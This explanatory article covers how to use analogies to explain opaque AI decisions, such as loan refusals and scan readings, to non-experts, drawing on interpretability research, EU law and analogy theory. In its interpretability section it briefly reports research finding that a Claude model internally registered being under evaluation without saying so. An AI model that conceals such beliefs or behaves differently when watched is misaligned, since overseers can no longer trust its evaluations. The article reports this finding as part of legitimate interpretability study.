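# Using analogies to explain opaque AI decisions to non-experts

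## How a model produces a decision and why it is hard to explain

People often use analogies to explain the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to a lay audience, meaning people with no training in machine learning. A bank may compare its credit scorer to an exam with a pass mark, and a hospital may compare a program that reads scans to a second pair of eyes. The listener might be a patient, a loan applicant, a juror, a newspaper reader or even a surgeon without that training. They need the comparison because the decision is often opaque, which means that the people it concerns cannot find out, or cannot follow, how it was made, and sometimes the developers cannot follow it either.

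### Models and training

Such a decision usually comes from a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than rules written by hand. A programmer writes the steps that a tax calculator follows, but for a model, the programmer writes only the general form of the calculation and a procedure for adjusting the numbers in it, which engineers call parameters or weights. A small credit model may have a few dozen parameters, while large language models have billions or trillions.

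Training works by correcting errors. A lender might have records of 50,000 old loans that show which borrowers repaid. The model's numbers start at arbitrary values. The training program computes a score for a past borrower, compares it with whether that borrower repaid, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, the scores fit the outcomes fairly well, and the lender freezes the numbers and starts using the model. Nobody chose the final values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Two models can even give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sensible pattern and the other on a coincidence in the old records.

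### From input to output

A scoring model turns an application into a list of numbers (income, years in the job, 1 for savings or 0 for none), does arithmetic on the list and returns a single number, which the lender compares with a threshold. In a neural network, the dominant kind of model today, the arithmetic runs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, modifies the total, often by replacing a negative result with zero, and passes it on. This modification lets the effect of one factor depend on all the others; without it, the layers would be equivalent to one long sum in which every factor had a fixed effect.

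A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The model's layers then rework these lists, mixing in information from other parts of the text, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "This application should be", the output might give "refused" 62% and "approved" 30%. The software picks one token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because of this randomness, a second run on the same application can end differently. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

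Many language models now write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This text is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. For a loan application, it might read: "Steady job, but no savings and one missed payment. The risk is too high, so refuse." The model generates this text token by token, like all its other text, and it may or may not report what actually led to the refusal.

### A loan decision with a reason, and one without

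Suppose a lender scores applicants by points. Everyone starts at 50. A steady job adds 10, savings add 20, and a missed payment takes off 15. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. There are only eight kinds of applicant:

| Steady job | Savings | Missed payment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | no | no | 60 | approved |
| no | yes | no | 70 | approved |
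| yes | yes | no | 80 | approved |
| no | no | yes | 35 | refused |
| yes | no | yes | 45 | refused |
| no | yes | yes | 55 | refused |
| yes | yes | yes | 65 | approved |

An applicant with a job, savings and a missed payment scores 65 and gets the loan. Take away the savings and the score is 45. The lender can now give the reason in a sentence: the applicant was 15 points short, and savings would have added 20. There is a second true reason, since without the missed payment the same applicant would have reached exactly 60. A letter that mentions only the savings is accurate and still leaves out something the applicant might want to know. (Whether this scorer counts as a model depends on where the points came from. If a credit manager picked them, it is an ordinary program; if training fitted them to old loans, it is a model, and a very readable one.)

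A model is harder to describe when the effect of each factor depends on the others. Savings might add 20 points for someone in steady work, 5 for someone without it, and nothing after a recent missed payment. Three yes-or-no factors give only eight cases, but each further factor doubles the number, so twenty give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. If the twenty factors do not interact, the whole scorer can be described with 21 numbers: the starting value and one for each factor. Letting factors interact in pairs adds another 190. If any combination can have its own effect, a complete description may need a table of more than a million rows, which would take about twelve days to read at one row a second without stopping.

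No short list of reasons can fully explain such a table. Even savings have no single weight, because the other nineteen factors can combine in 524,288 ways and savings may count differently in each. The lender can still change one answer at a time in an applicant's file and see which changes reverse the result, but the findings may apply only to that applicant.

A trained model is less arbitrary than this worst case because training picks up regularities, which can be stated more briefly than a table. But these regularities may not match reasons a person would recognise. The problem also affects models other than neural networks. A decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, is one of the simplest kinds of model. Yet *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) points out that hardly anyone will understand a tree with hundreds of branching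 points.

### Three kinds of opacity

Size is only one of the things that can prevent an applicant from understanding a decision. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people or things, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The three-factor scorer above is simple, but it is still opaque to an applicant if the lender will not disclose the points. Another is the audience's lack of technical skill. Even if the lender published the scorer's code in full, an applicant who cannot read code would not understand it. The last arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Even an expert with full access to the model cannot follow how the twenty interacting factors, or the billion parameters, produced this refusal.

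The remedies differ, so it helps to know which form is present. Secrecy can be remedied by disclosure, whether the lender volunteers it or a law compels it. When the audience lacks technical skill, the remedy is plain language, and analogies are most straightforward to use here because somebody knows the facts and only has to explain them. Neither remedy works for the last form, where an analogy may still convey what sort of process the model runs but cannot supply a reason that nobody has found. A bank that rents a language model from another company may face all three forms at once, and a comparison that makes the technology sound unfathomable can then help the bank withhold facts it could have disclosed.

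### What researchers can read inside a model

People can look inside a model without fully understanding what is there. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, illustrates this with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does. Similarly, anyone who holds a neural network's parameters can see every number but still has to work out most of their meaning. A business that only sends text to another company's model and gets text back can't see the parameters at all.

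Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what the numbers inside a network mean. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic still introduced its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Researchers have made a good deal of progress since. Their raw material is activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers, which a person cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator built from two language models. The first turns a list of activations into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list, and training rewards both models when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

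Researchers applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which, in their words, Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. This wording is anthropomorphic, meaning that it gives a machine human traits; the tool detected a pattern in the activations. Other methods supported the finding. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description can be wrong. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a model represents partway between input and output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*, but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

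Researchers now disagree about how much a single neuron can reveal. Older work had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and The Information covered the research under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions fit neurons well and that neurons behave predictably.

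Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a small open model is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases the neuron outputs the name John, which explains why it responds to such different topics. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

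Labelling a model's parts is not enough to explain a decision. Barez and colleagues stress that an analysis can find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most methods for tracing a computation account for a single token, although an answer may contain hundreds, and detailed tracing takes too many resources to be practical for the largest models. Barez and colleagues' strongest example is a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. One team published an explanation of these networks in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. Since experts have struggled to explain even these small networks, a confident account of why a commercial model refused a particular loan deserves some suspicion.

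Two leading industrial teams have moved away from complete explanation as a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has made a similar change, partly because newer models do more of their work without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written steps. A researcher with full access can sometimes say which concepts were active when a model produced an answer, but nobody can yet list the reasons for the answer and show that the list is complete.

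### Analogies and other explanations

An analogy explains something unfamiliar by applying relations from something familiar. Hüllermeier gives the underlying pattern as "A relates to B as C relates to D", and contrasts it with similarity, which connects only two things. Telling a refused applicant that the lender also refused someone with a similar file points out a similarity, whereas saying that points add up to a credit score the way prices add up to a shopping bill draws an analogy.

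In Hüllermeier's own proposal, all four items in the analogy come from the model's data, and a formula measures how well they fit the pattern. For values between 0 and 1, the fit is 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)| if the two differences have the same sign, and 0 if they do not. The values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 fit perfectly because both differences are 0.3. If the last value were 0.4, the fit would drop to 0.8. An analogy for a lay audience takes one side from everyday life, so no formula will score it and a person has to check the fit.

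An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the target, by comparing it to a familiar one, the source. Suppose the lender compares its points scorer (the target) to a shopping basket (the source) at an online shop that delivers free above a minimum spend. The mapping lists which part stands for which: items for factors, prices for points, a discount voucher for the missed payment, and the free-delivery minimum for the 60-point line. The 50 points that everyone starts with have no counterpart unless the basket comes with something already in it.

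A false inference is a wrong conclusion the audience draws about the target because it is true of the source. A shopper who is short of the minimum can add anything in the shop, so an applicant may conclude that a long tenancy or a good reference would help, when the scorer counts only three things. The comparison does not work at all for the twenty-factor model, because the price of bread does not normally depend on whether there is milk in the basket.

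An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. For the applicant who scored 45, "You had no savings" is faithful, but "You live in a high-risk area" is not, however plausible it sounds, because the scorer has no entry for addresses. The difference matters to anyone who must act on the result. They need appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer who is told that a missed payment led to a refusal can override it after learning that the missed payment was the bank's clerical error. An officer told only that the applicant lived in a high-risk area would have no reason to check the payment record.

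An after-the-fact explanation is one that a person or program produces once a decision has been made. The lender's letter about savings is an example. Two widely used software methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such explanations without examining the model's internals. In outline, such a program might run the twenty-factor model on several hundred near-copies of one application, with a few answers changed each time, and then fit a simple points scorer to the results. The applicant learns that savings mattered most and job history second. That can be a fair approximation for similar applications, but it reveals little about the rest of the million combinations. Barez and colleagues note that different methods of this general type can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a flaw in a method meant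 to explain the model.

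## Working out what the audience needs to know

The explainer first has to find out what the audience wants to know, because people who ask "Can you explain this?" might mean different things. A ranked list of factors from LIME or SHAP may help an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her, but it is little use to a juror who wants to know whose fault the refusal was. Four common questions are why the person was refused, whether they can rely on the answer, why nobody can say how the system works, and who is responsible for it. Analogies suit some of these questions much better than others.

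### Four questions behind a request for an explanation

**Why was I refused?** The applicant with a steady job, no savings and a missed payment scored 45, and the lender required 60. If the lender tells her only that the scorer works like an exam with a pass mark, she learns that her score was too low, which she could have guessed. The lender could send the same sentence to everyone it refuses, so it doesn't explain her refusal. The reason is in her file: savings would have added 20 points, and the missed payment took off 15. Once she has those facts, the exam comparison can help her see why a steady job did not make up for the lack of savings and the missed payment.

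**Can I rely on this answer?** Suppose a program flags a shadow on a patient's scan, and 30 of every 100 scans it flags turn out to show disease. Comparing the program to a smoke alarm helps her see why a hospital would use a detector that is often wrong and why she should still come back for a second test. But she can't learn the figure of 30 from the comparison. It has to come from the program's past results, preferably on patients like her. And if her smoke alarm at home goes off whenever she makes toast, she may conclude that she can ignore the program's warning too.

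A newspaper reader who learns that a language model's developers cannot fully explain it may suspect that they are hiding something. This reader needs to know what sort of process could produce something its own makers don't understand. Analogies help most with this kind of question, because a familiar process of the same sort answers it. For example, an explainer might compare training to the way thousands of walkers wear a path across a field. Anyone can see the whole path, but nobody planned the route, so no plan explains why it bends where it does. Training also works through a great many small adjustments, and nobody chooses the final result. The analogy does not explain why the model produced any particular output.

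Suppose a program misses a tumour and the patient's family asks who is responsible. If the hospital compares the program to a junior doctor, the family will hold the consultant who supervised it responsible. If the hospital compares it to a faulty scanner, they will hold the manufacturer responsible. Either comparison implies an answer that the law may not support. The family needs to know who chose the program, who could have overruled it, and who handles complaints.

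People often have more than one of these questions and may not express any of them clearly. It helps to ask what they would do with the answer. Someone who wants to reapply for a loan needs the facts in her file, while someone deciding whether to have a biopsy needs an error rate.

### What a refused applicant can demand in the EU

EU law sets a minimum for the first of these answers. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as a poor risk. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic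 involved" in automated decisions about them.

Lawyers have long disagreed about what that phrase entitles people to. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings ranging from a limited right to be informed to a full right to an explanation, and notes that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble.

The agency argued that it had told CK enough and that trade secrecy protected the rest. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient, because CK could not work out from it how the agency had reached its prediction about her. There were also clear signs that the information was wrong, since the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable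 to afford €10 a month. Vienna's city council nevertheless declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the council's decision in the city's administrative court, which put its questions to the Court of Justice.

The judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and that nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and CK must be able to see which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step of the calculation is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still provide an explanation when the calculation is complex.

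A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. With the points scorer, this takes three sentences: "You scored 45 and needed 60. We looked at your job, your savings and your payment record. You would have scored 65 with savings, or 60 without the missed payment."

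A lender can often do something similar with the twenty-factor model by changing one answer at a time and, if no single change reverses the refusal, trying each pair. This takes at most 210 runs, which a computer can do very quickly. The model's complexity is therefore a weak excuse for giving the applicant no explanation, even though some of the changes that would have reversed the decision may be beyond her control.

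None of this requires an analogy. The judgment does not discuss analogies, although it cites official guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples". An analogy might help make an explanation understandable, but it can't replace the account of what the company did. If the agency had told CK that its scorer was like a committee in which every member has one vote, it would have put "equal weighting" in friendlier terms, but she still could not have traced her own data through to the result.

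### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which matters most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope points out.

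The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must explain the decision, so a bank can't simply refer an applicant to its software supplier. This duty doesn't determine who must pay if the decision was wrong.

The GDPR provisions in CK's case concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 is wider, since it can also cover a loan refusal that an officer signs based on a score. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would normally govern a fully automated refusal. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer groups, argues that the court's account of "meaningful" information also applies to Article 86 because the wording is the same. That reading seems sensible, but BEUC is a campaigning organisation and its view does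 not bind a court.

On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, though the date is harder to establish than it should be. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that this left the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates, and the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among those exceptions.

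However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for the Annex III rules and has no separate entry for Article 86. The amended article on dates does not explain how the right could apply before those rules do. For now, an applicant would do best to rely on the GDPR where it covers the decision, and to treat December 2027 as the first date on which Article 86 clearly applies. Even then, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

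### Diagnosing the opacity first

Before choosing a comparison, the explainer needs to know whether the obstacle is secrecy, the audience's lack of technical skill or the model itself. CK's case shows how easily one can be mistaken for another. The Vienna court appointed an expert to list the minimum that the agency should disclose. The list included the data about CK that went into each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. That sounds very much like a points table. Comparing the system to a brain that nobody understands would have hidden from CK the main fact, that the agency could have said more and had chosen not to.

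The explainer can find out by putting a few questions to whoever runs the system:

1. Does anyone have a written rule, a list of inputs or a threshold that they have not disclosed? If so, they should disclose it, or give a proper reason why they can't.
2. Could the person affected follow that material? If not, someone should put it into plain language, perhaps with a comparison.
3. Could an expert with full access say why the system produced this result? Only if the answer is no does a comparison about a process nobody can follow become honest.

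An organisation's first answer about whether a decision can be explained may not be accurate. When a bank that rents its model says that nobody can explain a decision, it may mean that its contract gives it no access to the model's inner workings. A good check is to ask whether anyone has rerun the same application with one answer changed. If nobody has, the organisation could still find out more about the decision.

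### Could a simpler model have done the job?

A fourth check concerns the choice to build an opaque model in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to building an opaque model and then explaining it. She argued that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She recommended interpretable models instead, which designers keep simple enough for people to follow directly.

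Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with a short list of rules that a computer learned from Florida records. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A juror could apply the list by hand, and could also see that it treats young men and young women differently, which some would think a good reason to reject it.

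If Rudin is right about a given system, an analogy can do harm. Telling an applicant that a credit model is as hard to predict as the weather suggests that its opacity is unavoidable, when somebody may have chosen an opaque model over a simpler one. Suppose that a lender's opaque model predicts repayment correctly for 81 applicants in 100 and its points-based model does so for 80. The lender accepted opacity in return for one more correct prediction per hundred, or 500 over 50,000 loans. It may well have had sound commercial reasons, but it should explain those reasons instead of comparing the model to the weather.

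The usual reply is that for many tasks nobody knows a simple model that does equally well. Rudin's claim was strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as income or prior offences. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a letter or answer open-ended questions. Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), tried to make language models more readable by design. They forced most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were much easier to follow, but the models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones readable.

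There is also newer evidence against Rudin on tabular data, the kind her argument concerns. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. On average, it beat carefully tuned competing models on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. But an average across many datasets doesn't show whether a particular lender would gain anything from such a model. To find out, the lender has to build a simple model on its own records and compare the two. Before saying that a system's opacity is unavoidable, an explainer should ask for that comparison, at least where the system uses tabular data.

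### What people already believe

The audience will already have some picture of AI, and a new comparison has to compete with it. The largest collection of such pictures is in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing. The researchers asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", in the form "AI is like ___ because ___", and told people that accuracy was not the point. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

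People described AI in many different ways, most often as a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Another 5% described it as a library or encyclopedia, 3% as a teacher and 0.5% as a thief. About one person in seven described AI as something that finds or holds existing information, counting search engines, libraries and encyclopedias together.

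A 2025 poll of US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, provides more direct evidence on that belief. Nearly half said that a chatbot such as ChatGPT responds to a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth said that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The belief is no longer entirely wrong, because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. But the model still composes the reply token by token, and the reply may not match what the search found.

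Cheng and colleagues also found that the metaphors changed over time, with teachers, friends and assistants becoming more common and computers and search engines less common. Human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors' measured warmth rose by 41%, while their measured competence fell by 8%. These figures depend on the method. A language model judged whether a metaphor was human-like by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like whether or not the participant thinks AI resembles a person in any other way. The survey ended in August 2024, so the mix of metaphors may well be different now.

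The metaphors people used for AI were somewhat related to how far they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the survey date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. A survey like this can't show whether the metaphors influence trust or the other way round, but it does give an explainer a reason to ask what metaphor people already have in mind before offering another.

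The "because" in the survey question is worth borrowing, since people use the same source for different reasons. One participant compared AI to a dog because you train it by rewarding good behaviour. Another did so because a gentle dog may suddenly bite. An explainer who heard only "dog" would not know whether to build on the comparison or to deal with a fear. The reason shows which relation the person has carried over, and therefore what a new comparison has to keep or correct:

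| What the listener pictures | What may go wrong | What a comparison needs to bring out |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine or library | They assume that every reference the chatbot gives must exist somewhere | The model writes a new answer each time, even after a search |
| A calculator | They expect the same exact result on every run | Chance plays a part in a language model's choice of words |
| A professor who always has the answer | They accept a mistake because it sounds confident | Fluent wording is no evidence of accuracy |
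| A copying machine | They look for one original behind every sentence | Training blends patterns from a great many texts |

A librarian, for example, would be a poor comparison for someone in the first row because it would reinforce their mistaken belief. The same belief can mislead a loan applicant. If she thinks the bank's model searched the internet for information about her, she may ask what it found and worry about an old photograph or the debts of someone with the same name. For the three-factor scorer, the best response is to list the three facts it used. If she already understands that points add up to a total, the explainer can skip the analogy and just give her her own figures.

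## Choosing an analogy for a process nobody can fully describe

An applicant who thinks the bank's model looked her up online needs a different analogy from one who thinks a clerk wrote its rules. Whichever analogy the explainer chooses, nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at a refusal, whereas a biology teacher who compares the heart to a pump knows how the heart works. People do know how the model's developers trained it, what sort of arithmetic it does, how its answers change when the input changes, and how much of its internal workings researchers can interpret. An analogy can safely convey any of these facts, but an explainer who uses one to hint at the hidden reasons for a decision is guessing.

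### How analogies work

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, worked out which parts of a comparison carry over from source to target, and researchers now broadly accept the core of her theory. It separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object: the sun is yellow. A relation connects two or more: the planets revolve around the sun. People who understand an analogy drop most of the attributes and keep relations. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they conclude that electrons revolve around a nucleus, and they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. (Physicists gave up the orbits in the 1920s, so even this famous example leaves people with a false inference.)

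People also leave some relations out of an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people carry only the difference in mass over to the atom, even though the two facts have the same grammatical form. Gentner's explanation is that mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system in which mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on one another. If a planet outweighed the sun, for example, the sun would go round the planet. In both systems the force equals a constant times a product (of masses in one, of electric charges in the other) divided by the square of the distance. Gentner called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

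The principle matters to an explainer because people draw conclusions from connected relations. For example, someone might say of a warm house in winter that "heat is like water". The listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid, and that water flows out if the vessel is punctured. The lid is an isolated fact and suggests nothing new about the house. But the puncture causes the water to escape, so the listener can infer that heat will escape through a gap in the wall. In a later review, *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls such conclusions candidate inferences, because the listener matches part of a system and fills in the rest. False inferences arise in the same way, so a comparison rich enough to teach something can also mislead.

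In one early set of studies, people wrote down their interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb." Judges sorted what they wrote into attributes and relations, and found mostly relations. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information.

People are much worse at thinking of a good analogy than at understanding one. Gentner reports an experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked people to argue a case by analogy. The situations they were given paralleled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% of people used the film as their analogy, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. The first comparison an explainer thinks of is therefore likely to resemble the process on the surface but work differently.

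In an article for IBM, a writer with no coding experience describes learning that the inside of a language model looks like giant spreadsheets full of numbers, and still not understanding how it works. Gentner calls this kind of comparison a mere-appearance match. Formulas do relate a spreadsheet's cells to one another, but somebody normally wrote those formulas, so the comparison wrongly suggests that somebody also wrote the model's rules.

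Gentner also gives three tests for a finished analogy. Its parts must correspond consistently, its inferences must not contradict what people already know about the target, and those inferences should serve the purpose at hand. The second test is weak when people know little about the target. A student who hears that blood vessels are like pipes can reject the idea that they are made of copper, because she knows what flesh is. A loan applicant knows almost nothing about the model that would help her reject a wrong inference, so the explainer has to check the inferences for her.

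### A procedure for choosing one

The theory suggests five steps, which an explainer can work through on a sheet of paper:

1. Name the one relation to convey, in a plain sentence with no comparison in it. If nobody can vouch for that sentence, stop.
2. List several sources that this audience knows, and cross out any that share only an appearance or a name with the model.
3. Write the mapping part by part, and note the parts on either side that have no counterpart.
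4. List the false inferences. What would a sensible listener conclude next, and what would she do about it?
5. State the limit aloud, together with the comparison.

The second step allows a source that is new to the audience, as long as the explainer can tell it in a few sentences. Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, describe a classic experiment in which participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays, although rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Some participants had first read a story, new to them, about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. The story points to the solution of aiming many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. However, people in such experiments often fail to apply a story they remember well, so the explainer also has to spell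 out what each part of the story stands for.

Writing out the mapping makes the fourth step easier. Gentner notes that once people have lined up two systems, the differences between matching parts tend to stand out. People may not notice that a plant, unlike a frozen model, keeps growing after it is sold until they pair the gardener with a software developer.

Science teachers have a similar routine, the Teaching-With-Analogies strategy of Glynn, Duit and Thiele. *Teaching with Analogies*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, lists its six steps: introduce the target, review the source, identify the relevant features of both, map the similarities, indicate where the analogy breaks down, and draw conclusions. The guide's example compares a pulsar, a spinning star that sends out a narrow beam of radio waves, to a lighthouse. The star corresponds to the lamp, and the astronomer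 to the sailor who sees regular flashes. The guide then explains where the analogy breaks down. Unlike a lighthouse, a pulsar may spin 30 times a second, it emits mainly radio waves, and its beam need not be at right angles to its axis of spin.

The two routines overlap a good deal, but a teacher starts by defining the pulsar. Nobody can define the process behind an opaque refusal, so the procedure above starts from a single relation that somebody can vouch for. It also has a separate step for false inferences, because they can do more harm here. An applicant who believes that the bank cannot correct her file may never ask it to, which is more serious than a student believing that pulsars flash with visible light. There is rarely time to state all of an analogy's limits, so the ones worth stating are those that would change what the listener does.

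The teachers' last operation is worth borrowing. An explainer who asks listeners what they now conclude will hear some of the false inferences that the list missed. BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?* reports that Gray and Holyoak advise keeping the source and target in view together, perhaps with matching parts in the same colour, which would be easy in a letter.

Analogies designed with a written routine can still have faults. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants, most of whom had used a stepwise design tool systematically. Some of their analogies still required students to hold too much in mind at once, or included human-like motives without commenting on them. Both mistakes are easy to make when using analogies to explain AI.

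### Five comparisons and their mappings

Five non-human comparisons come up in explanations of AI, and each suits a different fact:

| Comparison | Relation to convey | What stands for what |
|---|---|---|
| A plant that grew | People set the conditions but did not design the result | Gardener: developer. Species, light and trellis: type of network, data and training method. Final shape: the model's finished numbers |
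| A baked cake | Training combines the records so that nobody can lift one out again | Ingredients: training records. Baking: training. Cake: finished model |
| A vote among millions | Many small signals add up to one result | Members: neurons. Size of each vote: weight. Count: the neuron's total |
| A locked box | People outside see only what goes in and what comes out | Box: model. Lock: secrecy or lack of access. Person outside: applicant, or a bank that rents the model |
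| A mapped worm | A complete list of parts is not an explanation | Wiring diagram: the model's numbers. Movements: its answers. Biologists: interpretability researchers |

None of these analogies explains a particular refusal. They also suit different systems. Analogies to growing or baking don't fit a lender's scorer if a credit manager picked its points.

### The plant

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, popularized the comparison between AI and a growing plant in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". In a footnote, Amodei explains that a grower picks the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows. But its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even afterwards.

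The same footnote lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, economies and human evolution. These are decent candidates for the second step. A snowflake has an intricate shape that nobody designed, but nobody guides it towards a goal, as a developer does when training a model. Many people steer an economy, but the audience may disagree about what they achieve. The plant is the better choice for most listeners because it has a gardener, who represents the developer.

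The worst false inference from comparing an AI model to a grown plant is that nobody is responsible for what it does. People don't usually blame a nursery for the angle of a branch, but the developer chose the model's data and decided what to reward, and the bank decided to use the result on loan applicants. When a company describes its own product as grown, it should tell listeners who trained it and who decided to use it. Amodei's essay makes the comparison while calling the lack of understanding unacceptable and arguing for more research, but a lender's complaints department might well use it as an excuse.

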